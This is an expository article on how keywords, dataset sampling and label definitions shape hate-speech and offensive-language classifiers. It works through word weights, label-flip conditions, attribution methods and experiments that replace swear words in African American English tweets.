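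Founta's sampling would also have created some association between offensive words and abuse under any instructions, because the boosted tweets all contained an offensive word and sounded very negative, while most of the random tweets were ordinary posts. The version that Yin and Zubiaga analyzed had about 20,000 more tweets than the original paper describes. In that version, 32% of tweets were abusive or hateful, while those labels made up under 20% of the judgments in the original. Founta and colleagues had planned to add more boosted tweets, which would explain the increase and would have strengthened the association.

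AbuseEval allows a cleaner test of annotation because it has exactly the same tweets as OLID. Under OLID's labels, keywords are 5.1 times as common in offensive tweets as in the rest. Under the labels of Caselli and colleagues, they are only 2.3 times as common in abusive tweets as in the rest. Since no tweet changed, the whole difference comes from the relabelling. (It doesn't show whether the narrower definition or the more careful annotators made the difference, because both changed at once.)

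Caselli and colleagues also tested how far a word list alone could get. They flagged every tweet that contained one of 861 strongly offensive words and measured the result with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

The word list scored 0.722 on OLID's test set, averaged over the two classes, not very far behind the 0.828 of the competition's best system, a BERT model. On AbuseEval's labels, the list scored 0.657. Caselli and colleagues conclude that abuse depends less on vocabulary than offensiveness does. The keyword counts support this conclusion, but the list's lower score is weaker evidence than it first appears. Their own BERT model reached only 0.716 on AbuseEval, so the new labels seem to be harder to predict by any method.

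### What BERT picked up

Yin and Zubiaga next fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and tested it on unseen texts from the same dataset. They ran the training eight times per dataset and averaged the results.

On all three datasets, BERT tended to classify implicit abuse, which contains no keyword, as normal. It also tended to label benign profanity and other harmless uses of keywords as offensive, though this tendency was weaker.

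The false alarms were most common on Founta, followed by AbuseEval, and much rarer on Davidson. Founta and Davidson have nearly the same proportion of normal texts among those with a keyword, at 17% and 16%, but they differ in how many normal texts have no keyword. Davidson has only 171, while Founta has more than 62,000, which makes it a useful shortcut for a classifier to treat texts without a keyword as normal and texts with one as not normal.

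Part of Davidson's advantage may also be an artifact of the keyword list. If a harmless tweet has a keyword only because "bird" is on the list, BERT can classify it correctly without being able to recognize benign profanity. Yin and Zubiaga acknowledge that some slurs on their lists have harmless meanings, and they advise readers to focus on the qualitative pattern.

After being trained on Davidson, BERT sometimes labelled even normal texts without keywords as offensive, which it seldom did after training on the other two datasets. It had seen very few such texts, and 83% of its training examples were offensive or abusive. Its poor results on Davidson's implicit abuse are hard to interpret because the dataset contains only 22 examples of it, which the researchers had to split between training and testing.

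A keyword could also make abuse look less serious. On every dataset, BERT often labelled abuse that contained a keyword as merely offensive. Offensive texts contain keywords more often than abusive ones do in all three collections, so a swear word is better evidence for the milder label. Davidson and colleagues' classifier made the same kind of mistake. It scored 0.90 overall but misclassified almost 40% of the hate speech, with a precision of 0.44, a recall of 0.61 and an F1 score of 0.51 for that class.

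### Testing on somebody else's data

Researchers ordinarily collect and label their test texts in the same way as their training data, so any shortcut that works in training also works in the test. Yin and Zubiaga therefore also tested each model on the other two datasets. The scores below are macro-averaged, so abuse, offensive language and normal text count equally, however many examples each has.

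| Trained on | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on AbuseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.752 | 0.633 | 0.477 |
| Founta | 0.582 | 0.738 | 0.544 |
| AbuseEval | 0.466 | 0.582 | 0.634 |

The model trained on Davidson scored 0.752 on its own dataset but only 0.477 on AbuseEval. Part of this 0.275 drop occurred because AbuseEval is a harder test, on which even the model trained on AbuseEval scored only 0.634. Roughly 0.12 of the drop reflects the harder test, and the remaining 0.16 reflects the unsuitable training data.

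Training data can be unsuitable in at least two ways. The model may have learned to rely on words that mean something different, or appear less often, in the new dataset, or it may have learned a different definition of abuse. AbuseEval counts a tweet that calls a man a sociopath as abuse, but in the Davidson data "abuse" means hate speech, which doesn't include an insult to one man's character. Someone who understood every tweet and applied Davidson and colleagues' definition perfectly would still give many wrong answers on AbuseEval.

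The cross-dataset scores can't separate these explanations, because the models transferred worst between Davidson and AbuseEval, which differ most in both their keywords and their definitions. Davidson and Founta both define their narrowest class as hate speech, and their models transferred somewhat better to each other, although one dataset has three times the keyword intensity of the other. This suggests that definitions matter a good deal, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

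Within a single dataset, the training and test labels follow the same definition of abuse, so mismatched definitions cannot explain why BERT missed implicit abuse much more often than abuse with keywords. The obvious explanation is that BERT relied on keywords, but implicit abuse may also be harder to detect because some of it is sarcastic or depends on context.

To isolate the effect of labels, Caselli and colleagues trained BERT on the same texts twice, once with OLID's labels and once with AbuseEval's, which treat less swearing as a violation. They tested both versions on HatEval, a separate dataset of hate speech against immigrants and women. The score rose from 0.528 with OLID's labels to 0.591 with AbuseEval's. The version trained on AbuseEval's labels flagged fewer tweets overall. It correctly left alone 67% of non-hateful tweets, up from 40%, but caught 51% of hateful ones, down from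 71%.

Yin and Zubiaga also trained on two datasets and tested on the third. This scored 0.571 on AbuseEval, higher than training on either dataset alone, and most of the gain was in the abuse class. Together, the two datasets' narrow definitions seem to have covered more of AbuseEval's broad one. On Davidson, the combined training data did slightly worse than Founta alone.

Current classifiers still perform much better on some datasets than on others. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four public classifiers on four datasets. One of them, Cardiff-RoBERTa, had an F1 score of 90.8 out of 100 on Davidson but 68.8 on a collection of comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, scored 85.3 on a set of machine-written hate speech and 55.5 on the same collection of comments. Definitions again explain part of the gap, since that collection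 grades severity on a continuous scale and someone has to choose the cutoff for hate speech. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews earlier work on such drops and attributes them to a combination of associations between words and labels, uneven sampling and inconsistent definitions.

Classifiers do even worse on random samples of real posts. In *HateDay*, their average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, was 40% on existing research datasets but 9.4% on random tweets. Some of that gap is unavoidable because average precision falls when the target class is rarer. Tonneau and colleagues attribute part of the rest to classifiers confusing offensive tweets with hateful ones, as they also found in their 2026 study.

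### Newer datasets and old labels

Researchers still use the older collections, often with simpler labels than their creators gave them. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (2025) combines Davidson's "hate speech" and "offensive" labels into a single "hateful" class, and *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) does the same for its two-label experiments. The original annotators had labeled 93% of the 20,620 tweets in this combined class "offensive" rather than "hate speech".

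Merging the "offensive" and "hateful" labels links swearing to hate much more strongly than the annotators intended. A model trained on the merged labels may classify "Damn, the train is late again" as hateful because people labelled similar swearing offensive.

The merged data also makes weak classifiers look good. A program that called every tweet hateful would have a precision of 83.2% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 score of 90.8, the same as Cardiff-RoBERTa's score on Davidson. If Zhang and colleagues also counted offensive tweets as hateful, Cardiff-RoBERTa did no better on Davidson than that program would.

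Larger collections inherit the same labels. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026) reduces the labels of 16 datasets in four languages to "hate" and "neutral". This merged hateful and offensive texts in three datasets, and AbuseEval's abusive tweets also became "hate". The paper calls this a simplification that readers should keep in mind when comparing datasets. MetaHate combines 36 datasets into about 1.2 million comments, 20.6% of them labelled as hate. In *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers*, Chapagain and colleagues (2025) found that the hateful comments often contained slurs and the f-word, but also "idiot" and "black". They didn't report how often these words appear in the other comments, so the finding suggests that such keywords are common in hateful comments but doesn't measure how much the label depends on them.

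*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) describes a dataset that includes 11,498 texts labelled by people, who also marked the part of each toxic text that made it toxic. The median marked passage was one word long, and slurs, swear words and insults such as "stupid" were marked most often. In a third of cases, though, annotators marked the whole sentence.

The same dataset ties labels to the names of groups. Annotators judged 75% of the texts about Black people toxic, but only 33% of those about Native Americans. A classifier trained on these texts could learn to treat the word "black" as a sign of toxicity, although it is neither a profanity nor a slur.

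## How one word moves a text across the threshold

When particular words in a dataset often appear with one label, training gives those words a large effect on the classifier's score. If the classifier gives each word a weight, readers can calculate this effect by hand and see why a swap flips the label of one text but not another.

### Where a word's weight comes from

One of the simplest word-weight classifiers is naive Bayes, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*. It ignores the order of the words and treats each one as independent evidence about the label. To train it, a developer puts the offensive texts in one pile and all other texts in another, then counts the words in each pile. The weight of a word *w* is the natural logarithm of its frequency in the offensive pile divided by its frequency in the other pile:

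*weight(w) = ln [frequency of w among offensive texts ÷ frequency of w among other texts]*

A word equally common in both piles has a ratio of 1 and a weight of 0. Words more common in the offensive pile have positive weights, and words less common there have negative ones.

The logarithm comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that a text is offensive equal the odds for any text in the training data, multiplied by the frequency ratio of each word in the text. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

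*score = ln(offensive training texts ÷ other training texts) + the weights of the words in the text*

The first term is the same for every text. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, write naive Bayes in this form.

In this invented example, each pile contains 100,000 words. "Shit" appears 180 times in the offensive pile and 20 times in the other, so its ratio is 9 and its weight is ln 9, or about 2.2. "Crap" appears 91 times in the offensive pile and 50 times in the other, so its ratio is 1.82 and its weight is about 0.6.

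The two words mean much the same thing, but the formula uses only counts. "Crap" could have the lower weight because people use it more in harmless complaints, or because annotators are less willing to label it offensive. Searching for "shit" to find offensive examples would raise that word's weight further. If we treat all keywords as a single word, the ratios in the last section would give that word a weight of about 2.3 in Founta and colleagues' data but only 0.04 in Davidson and colleagues'.

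If a word appears in only one pile, the ratio contains a zero, so developers usually add one to every count. With two equally large piles, a word that appears once in the offensive pile and never in the other then has a ratio of 2 and a weight of 0.7. That is more than the weight of "crap" in the example, even though it is based on a single text. If a word appears in neither pile, naive Bayes ignores it, so replacing "shit" with an old-fashioned substitute that never appears in the training data has the same effect as deleting "shit".

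Davidson and colleagues' classifier uses logistic regression, which learns all the weights together, so words that tend to occur together do not count double (O'Connor, 2020, *Logistic Regression Classifiers*). Naive Bayes, which calculates each weight separately, might give a high weight to "piece" because of the phrase "piece of shit", while logistic regression can put most of the weight on "shit".

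### The condition for a flip

Take a text that contains one swear word, and suppose that the constant and the weights of all the other words sum to −0.8. For instance, if a quarter of the training texts were offensive, the constant would be ln(1/3), or −1.1, and the other words would contribute 0.3. The logistic function converts the total score into a probability:

*probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))*

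The table compares this text with a second one, in which the rest sums to 0.5.

| Sum of the rest | With the strong word (2.2) | With the mild word (0.6) | Flip at a threshold of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | Score 1.4, probability 0.80 | Score −0.2, probability 0.45 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Score 2.7, probability 0.94 | Score 1.1, probability 0.75 | No |

The swap lowers the score by 1.6 in both texts, but only the first crosses the threshold.

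A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0. If *r* is the sum of the rest, the label flips exactly when the strong word brings the score to at least 0 and the mild word does not:

*−(strong weight) ≤ r < −(mild weight)*

In the example, swapping the words changes the label only if *r* is at least −2.2 and less than −0.6. With either word, the classifier labels the text "not offensive" if *r* is below that range and "offensive" if it is above. The width of the range, 1.6, is the difference between the two words' weights.

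A different threshold moves the range without changing its width. At 0.6, the usual setting for Detoxify, the score has to reach ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so the label flips when *r* lies between −1.8 and −0.2. How often a swap flips labels in a collection of posts also depends on how many posts fall within the range, so it cannot be calculated from the two weights alone.

The mix of training texts affects whether a swap changes the label, because it determines the constant. In the Davidson data, about 83% of the tweets are offensive or hateful, which would give naive Bayes a constant of about 1.6. A short post whose other words were all neutral would then be labeled "offensive" with either swear word. With the constant of −1.1 from the example, swapping the swear words would change the post's label.

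Many word-weight classifiers also give weights to pairs of neighbouring words, so "damn" could raise the score while "damn good" lowers it. Wang and Manning found that adding pairs raised the accuracy of naive Bayes on 50,000 film reviews from 83.6% to 86.6%. In these classifiers, swapping a word also changes every pair that contains it, so the "strong weight" in the condition has to include the weights of those pairs.

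Wang and Manning also got slightly better results by counting each word once per text, however often it appeared. With this method, if a post contains "shit" twice and a researcher replaces only one with "crap", the classifier still counts "shit" and now counts "crap" as well. In the example, the supposedly milder version would score 0.6 higher.

### What changes with BERT

BERT has no fixed weight for a word because it represents each word as a list of numbers that varies with context. Before fine-tuning, "shit" and "crap" already have similar representations because they occur in similar sentences in BERT's original training text. Labelled examples with "shit" can therefore also change how BERT scores "crap", whereas a word-weight classifier has to estimate the weight of "crap" from labelled texts that contain it.

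Fine-tuning can still separate the two words. Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers, "shit" as (1.0, 0.9) and "crap" as (1.0, 0.7). These are close together, but if the final layer multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 8, the words contribute 7.2 and 5.6 to the score, a difference of 1.6, as in the word-weight example. Training increases such a multiplier, or moves the representations further apart, whenever doing so makes the scores fit the labels better. BERT has hundreds of numbers per word and many layers that combine them, but it can turn a small difference between representations into a large difference in score in the same way.

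Context can also change how much the swear word matters. A fine-tuned model can learn that "damn" adds praise in "a damn good actor" and hostility in "the damn immigrants next door". The effects of the strong and mild words then vary with the rest of the text, so the range in the flip condition no longer applies. A flip still requires the original version to score at or above the threshold and the edited version to score below it.

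This weakens the dependence on keywords but does not remove it. Without enough harmless uses of a swear word in the training data, a model gains little accuracy by learning from the context and may flag every use.

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, found errors of this kind in a BERT model that they had fine-tuned to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. The model labelled "dogs pee more than they poo" toxic, along with a comment that used the f-word to call the basketball player Kobe Bryant the best ever. The most similar toxic comments in the training data used the same words in insults and angry messages. The model classified about 93% of test comments correctly, but only about 10% of the comments were toxic, so labelling every comment harmless would have been correct for about 90% of them.

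### How many separate edits could change the answer

Some labeling tasks depend on a single word, while in others several different edits could each change the right answer. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, turned this difference into a measurement. Their starting point is a formula for functions whose inputs are strings of two symbols:

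*s(f, x) = the number of positions i for which f(x) ≠ f(x with symbol i changed)*

Here *f* is the rule that assigns labels and *x* is one input. Suppose each text has three words, and each word is either a keyword or neutral. A word-list rule flags a text that contains at least one keyword, while a parity rule flags a text that contains an odd number of them.

| Keywords in the text | Sensitivity of the word-list rule | Sensitivity of the parity rule |
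|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |

Under the parity rule, any single change alters the label. Under the word list, a text with one keyword changes its label only if someone replaces that keyword, and a text with two keeps its label whichever one they replace. The average number of single changes that alter the label, across all eight possible texts, is 0.75 for the word list and 3 for parity.

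The first row shows a problem with applying this formula to real language. Any word in a harmless text could in principle become a swear word, but in most sentences that is an unlikely choice. Hahn and colleagues therefore use a language model to generate plausible replacements, and measure how much the label score varies among them. They also allow changes to groups of words, since altering one adjective in a row of three may achieve nothing. Their full measure, block sensitivity, divides the text into the separate groups *P₁* to *Pₖ* that give the highest total:

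*bs(f, x) = maximum over all divisions of [variance of f when P₁ changes + … + variance of f when Pₖ changes]*

The film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" stayed positive under all ten plausible replacements for one adjective, so the variance was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", replacements for "funny" included "bleak" and "honest", and the variance was 0.58. Changes elsewhere, such as replacing "bad behavior" with "bad movies", could also turn the second review negative. Its block sensitivity was 1.88, compared with 0.93 for the first.

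Hahn and colleagues proved that classifiers that average the contributions of single words or short phrases have limited block sensitivity, however long the text is:

*bs(f, x) ≤ 2L²C²k²*

*C* is the largest contribution any word or phrase can make, *k* is the number of words in a phrase, and *L* measures how steeply the output responds to the average. Such classifiers can't represent a task in which very many separate edits each change the answer.

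They then estimated the sensitivity of 15 language tasks. Judging whether a review is positive had low sensitivity, and tasks that need reasoning, such as deciding whether one statement follows from another, had the highest. A simple classifier that averages word representations improved more over always guessing the most common label when the task was less sensitive (a correlation of −0.71 between sensitivity and improvement). This correlation did not appear for RoBERTa, a variant of BERT.

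None of the 15 tasks involves offensive language, abuse or hate speech, so the results do not show how sensitive detection of these is to a change of wording, but their definitions suggest that the sensitivity differs. If "offensive" means any profanity, the label of "Damn, the train is late again" depends only on "damn". The hate-speech label of "I hate immigrants" could change if the text were edited in any of at least three places, to "I love immigrants", "I hate cauliflower" or "Never hate immigrants". A classifier that relies on one word will probably do better at detecting profanity than hate speech, but this would need to be measured.

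Sensitivity in this sense is a property of the correct labels, so a flip that reflects it is justified. Hahn and colleagues distinguish it from brittleness, where a small edit causes an error by changing a model's output although the correct label stays the same. They also expect datasets in which single words happen to predict the labels to have lower sensitivity. This would make word-based shortcuts easier to learn, since networks seem to learn simple rules first. In an experiment with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, they found that the networks fitted low-sensitivity functions perfectly but did little better than chance on high-sensitivity ones after 100,000 training steps.

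They conjecture that models like BERT succeed because training on ordinary text produces complex, context-dependent representations, and fine-tuning adds only a simple, low-sensitivity classifier on top. If that is right, the representations can distinguish many uses of "damn" while the classifier still relies on a few features that happened to predict the labels in the training data.

### Measuring a word's influence

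Because BERT has no list of word weights, researchers estimate the influence of each word in a particular text. One popular method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), deletes random sets of words from the text and records the classifier's score for each shortened version. It then fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight, with versions closer to the original counting for more in the fit. Each word's weight is the estimate of its influence.

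In *Explaining Hate Speech Classification with Model-Agnostic Methods*, Nandini and Schmid (2023) fine-tuned a BERT model on 1,430 tweets from each of Davidson and colleagues' three classes, then applied LIME to it. In a tweet that the model labelled hate speech, "ass" had an influence of 0.50, the f-word 0.49, and a slur for Native Americans 0.35. Each general profanity pushed the tweet towards "hate" more than the only word that named a group. This is a single example, but it is consistent with the confusion between swearing and hate that Tonneau and colleagues found in ordinary tweets.

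Other uses of LIME give similar results. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* reports that its model labelled a Davidson tweet "hate" with a probability of 64%, and that a sexist insult influenced this label most. The paper concludes from a few such posts that derogatory keywords drive its models' predictions. This is plausible, but a few posts are not enough to establish it. *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (2021) uses LIME together with a measure of each word's importance across the whole model, and also finds that strong language drives the hate predictions.

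Words other than swear words can also influence a classifier. *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection* (2023) examines the ten words that most influenced a multilingual BERT model in each of four countries. The model classified extreme speech as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Of the 40 words, nine were slurs and 12 were names of targeted groups. Five of the slurs came from Brazil, while group names outnumbered slurs in Germany, India and Kenya.

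Ebert and colleagues used a different method, input salience, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to a tiny change in a word's representation. They averaged the results over all the toxic comments in their training data and selected the ten words with the highest salience, including "shit", "ass", "stupid" and "idiot". They then tested each word by inserting it at a random position in 10,000 harmless comments and masking it wherever it occurred in 8,858 toxic ones.

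| Words tested | Average rise in toxic probability when inserted | Average fall when masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words with the highest salience | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Ten words most associated with the toxic label | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 13 identity terms, such as "gay" and "muslim" | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The words in the second row come from a count-based statistic similar to the naive Bayes weight. Counts alone therefore predicted much of what changed the model's output, although salience predicted more. The average for identity terms is low, but some of the errors were serious. A comment that called something disrespectful "to gay and all other people" had a toxic probability of 0.85.

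This is strong evidence that single words affect this model's scores. It doesn't show how many labels changed, because an average rise of 0.41 could take a comment from 0.05 to 0.46, still below a threshold of 0.5. Ebert and colleagues also didn't replace strong words with milder ones. If masking "shit" lowers a comment's score, replacing it with "crap" might lower it only slightly or almost as much.

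### Why influence does not guarantee a flip

In the word-weight example, the strong word has a weight of 2.2 in both texts, but swapping it changes the label of only one. An influence score measures one word's contribution, so it can't predict on its own whether a swap will change the label, which also depends on the threshold, the rest of the text and the replacement word.

LIME computes its scores by deleting words, so they don't measure the effect of any particular replacement. Deletions can also leave ungrammatical fragments unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier may respond to the odd wording as well as to the missing word. *Double Trouble* (2021) tested a version of LIME that fills the gaps with words chosen by BERT. The edited sentences looked more natural, but on film reviews its scores matched people's judgments of which words were important slightly less well than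 the original LIME scores did.

*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) also separates two meanings of a word's "influence". A word is necessary for a label to the extent that changing the word changes the label, and sufficient to the extent that the label stays the same when other words change. In a post with two strong profanities, each may be sufficient for the label "offensive", in which case neither is necessary and replacing only one will not flip the label.

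Balkır and colleagues estimated a word's necessity and sufficiency by masking random groups of words and using a language model trained on harmless text to fill the gaps. For one hate-speech classifier, "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 in "These women disgust me so much" but only 0.20 when "Muslims" replaced "women". The word "Muslims" was sufficient by itself for the hate-speech label, so the rest of the sentence hardly mattered.

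They compared their measures with LIME and with SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's score among the words in a text. The table shows three BERT classifiers' average results for the word "Muslims" in openly hateful test sentences. The last column gives the share of neutral or positive sentences about Muslims that each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Training data and label | SHAP | LIME | Necessity | Sufficiency | Wrongly flagged |
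|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, abuse | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.37 | −0.032 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.89 | −0.002 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 78% |

SHAP scores the first two classifiers almost the same, although one wrongly flags more than three times as many sentences as the other. LIME puts the influence of "Muslims" in the third classifier at about zero, although that classifier flags most harmless sentences containing the word. Sufficiency separates the classifiers much better. These results concern the name of a group, but the methods are not specific to such names, so LIME and SHAP could be just as misleading about swear words.

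Necessity is the closest of these measures to a swap test, but Balkır and colleagues allowed almost any replacement that fits the sentence, including a whole clause. A word can therefore have high necessity because most replacements remove the insult, even if a milder insult would leave the label unchanged.

For some methods, the limitation is mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, such as SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a text and its average output for a set of comparison texts. They proved that two models can have identical scores for an input and respond completely differently when part of it changes. Without further assumptions about the model, someone who uses only these scores to predict its response can do no better than guess. The proof applies to flexible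 models such as neural networks, but not to linear models, whose weights determine how the output changes. It does not cover LIME, but LIME approximates a model only near the original text and can fail for larger changes.

This matters for tools that act on influence scores. *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield, 2026) describes a system for programmers' forums that highlights the offensive words in a comment and suggests alternatives. For a complaint about an unexplained downvote, it might suggest "pointless" in place of the f-word. The highlighting shows the writer which word to reconsider, but not whether the new comment would get a different label. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by querying the model repeatedly. For a pair of swear words, that means running the classifier on both versions of the text.

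## Experiments that replace the swear word

Harris and colleagues wanted to know whether swear words explain why classifiers so often flag African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They ran their two classifiers on about 6,000 tweets before and after replacing the swear words.

### How the researchers reworded the tweets

Harris and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model on 24,783 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset and another on part of Founta and colleagues' dataset. They had to download the tweets again from Twitter, where many had disappeared, and recovered 50,487 of the Founta tweets, 9% of them labelled "abusive". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) lists 27,150 abusive tweets in the full set of 99,996, or 27%. The second model was therefore trained on far fewer abusive tweets than the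 BERT model that Yin and Zubiaga trained on the full set, so the two models may behave differently.

For the test, the researchers took 50,000 tweets from a separate public collection. An automatic dialect classifier had given each one at least a 90% probability of being AAE. They looked for swear words with the "Swear" category of LIWC2007, a dictionary psychologists use to count types of words. The category lacked many swear words common in AAE, so the researchers added their own.

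They chose the replacements with word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Cosine similarity measures how close two such lists are:

*similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)*

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. But words that occur in similar contexts, such as "Monday" and "Tuesday", can have different meanings, and the formula does not give milder words a higher score.

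It is hard to find a milder replacement for a swear word that keeps the insult. *Modeling Profanity and Hate Speech in Social Media with Semantic Subspaces* (2021) lists the nearest neighbours of several German profanities, and most are misspellings of the same word. When the researchers subtracted the part of the representation that carried profanity, the neighbours of the German word for "asshole" became "man", "woman" and "significant other", which are polite but no longer insulting. Harris and colleagues' examples include some replacements that are still profane and others that lose the insult.

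### What happened to the labels

The table gives the share of tweets that received each label. The "normal" rows are what remains after subtracting the published figures from 100%.

| Classifier and label | All 50,000 tweets | Swear-word tweets, original | Swear-word tweets, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson-trained, "hate" | 0.89% | 2.46% | 1.93% |
| Davidson-trained, "offensive" | 28.46% | 96.18% | 64.07% |
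| Davidson-trained, "normal" | 70.65% | 1.36% | 34.00% |
| Founta-trained, "hate" | 5.42% | 27.89% | 5.50% |
| Founta-trained, "abusive" | 19.89% | 67.77% | 51.04% |
| Founta-trained, "normal" or "spam" | 74.69% | 4.34% | 43.46% |

Swear words affect the output of both classifiers. Before the rewording, each flagged more than 95% of the tweets under one label or another. Afterwards, the Davidson-trained model flagged 66% and the Founta-trained model flagged 57%.

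These rates are still high, since the Davidson-trained model labelled only about 19% of tweets outside the swear-word sample offensive. Something left in the reworded tweets was therefore still leading to the offensive label. Some of them still contained swear words. The training data may explain more of the effect, because Davidson's collection has so little ordinary language that a model trained on it could easily label tweets offensive based on the slang and tone that surround swearing.

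Harris and colleagues also tested whether grammar affected the labels. They listed typical AAE forms, such as "finna" (about to), habitual "be" and "ain't", and compared the tweets that contained them with the rest. The results barely differed. In the full collection, the Davidson-trained model called 28.3% of tweets with AAE auxiliary verbs offensive, compared with 28.5% of all tweets. This comparison provides limited evidence because nearly all the tweets were probably AAE. A proper test would compare each sentence with a version in standard English grammar, which the researchers recommend for future work.

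### Net changes and flip rates

The fall from 96.18% to 64.07% is a net change. It is tempting to read it as "32% of the tweets flipped", but tweets can move in both directions, and a net change counts only the difference:

*share after − share before = share that gained the label − share that lost it*

If 10 tweets out of 100 lose a label and none gain it, the net change is −10 points. It is also −10 points if 40 lose the label and 30 others gain it. A flip rate counts every text whose label changes:

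*flip rate = number of texts with a different label after the swap ÷ number of texts tested*

Some researchers count only particular flips. *Macro* (2026), which is about generating edited texts to explain a classifier's decisions, uses a "hard label flipping rate", the share of edited texts that receive one label chosen in advance. A text that flips to any other label counts as a failure. *Noisy Self-Training with Data Augmentations for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection Tasks* (2023) separately reports "positive shifts", from non-offensive to offensive, and "negative shifts", from offensive to non-offensive. This is more informative than a single rate because the two shifts can't cancel out.

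Harris and colleagues don't give a flip rate, but one can be estimated from their counts of tweets that moved to a harsher label. If the sample had exactly 6,000 tweets, the Davidson-trained model labeled about 148 of them "hate" before the rewording and 116 after it. Of those 116, 109 had moved up from "offensive" or "normal", so only about seven of the original 148 kept the label and about 141 lost it. In total, about 250 tweets gained or lost the "hate" label, although the number with that label fell by only 32, or about half a percent of the sample.

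The same calculation across all three labels gives a flip rate between 36% and 39%. About 2,016 tweets moved to "normal", 166 moved to a harsher label, and up to 141 more may have moved from "hate" to "offensive". For the Founta-trained model, the possible range is much wider, from roughly 48% to 74%, because the published figures don't show how many tweets went from "hate" to "abusive" and how many went straight to "normal".

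### When milder wording gets a harsher label

With the Davidson-trained model, the rewording moved 57 tweets from "normal" to "offensive", one from "normal" to "hate" and 108 from "offensive" to "hate". With the Founta-trained model, it moved 133 from "normal" to "abusive", 12 from "normal" to "hate" and 217 from "abusive" to "hate".

The Davidson-trained model labelled only about 82 of the original tweets "normal" despite their swearing, and 58 of those got a harsher label after rewording removed the swear word. Harris and colleagues call these cases rare, which is true of the whole sample, but they make up most of the tweets that the model had first labelled "normal".

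Replacing a swear word can easily change a three-label classifier's output from "offensive" to "hate", because the classifier picks the label with the highest score and a swear word may support one label more than another. Suppose a tweet scores 2.0 for "offensive", 1.2 for "hate" and 0.4 for "normal", and that the swear word contributes 1.2 to the first score and 0.3 to the second. Replacing it with a neutral word lowers "offensive" to 0.8 and "hate" to 0.9, so the label becomes "hate" even though both scores have fallen. This explanation fits the training data, in which profanity is better evidence for "offensive" than for "hate", but Harris and colleagues did not publish the scores that would confirm it.

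Most of the harsher labels probably come from quirks of each classifier. If some replacements really were worse than the originals, both classifiers should tend to give the same tweets harsher labels. Harris and colleagues found only seven tweets that moved to a harsher label with both. About ten would overlap by chance if the 166 tweets that one classifier labeled more harshly were unrelated to the 362 that the other did.

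### What the published pairs changed

Harris and colleagues published eight of their tweets in both versions.

| Replacement | What the tweet is about | Davidson-trained | Founta-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ass" → "butt" | A complete stranger who "knew about her ass" | offensive → normal | normal → normal |
| "ass" → "butt" | A woman's name followed by "dry ass" | offensive → offensive | abusive → abusive |
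| "ass" → "butt" | Someone with nothing wrong with "yo ass" | hate → normal | abusive → abusive |
| "hell" → "h***" | Wanting one wrestler to beat another | offensive → normal | hate → normal |
| Racial slur → "man" | A friend who passes on private business | hate → offensive | abusive → normal |
| Racial slur → "man" | Telling a friend "you my [slur] bruh" | hate → offensive | abusive → abusive |
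| Sexist insult → "people" | Women who "don't mean us NO good" | offensive → normal | hate → normal |
| Both of the above | Too many people with relationship problems | offensive → hate | abusive → normal |

Changing "ass" to "butt" flips the Davidson-trained model's label for two of the three tweets, but the model still labels the "dry ass" tweet offensive. The change flips none of the Founta-trained model's labels. The rest of the "dry ass" tweet may already score high enough to be labeled offensive, or the models may be treating "dry butt" as an insult.

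Even these swaps may change more than the strength of the word. Harris and colleagues point out that AAE often uses "ass" for emphasis, so "yo ass" means roughly "you", and "her ass" in the stranger tweet may just mean "her". The broken idiom, as well as the milder word, could affect the classifier's label.

The edit to the "hell" tweet changes the least, because it alters only how the word looks and every reader recognises the censored form. Both classifiers nevertheless changed their labels to "normal". One had previously labelled the tweet "hate", which is wrong for a remark about a wrestling match under any of the usual definitions.

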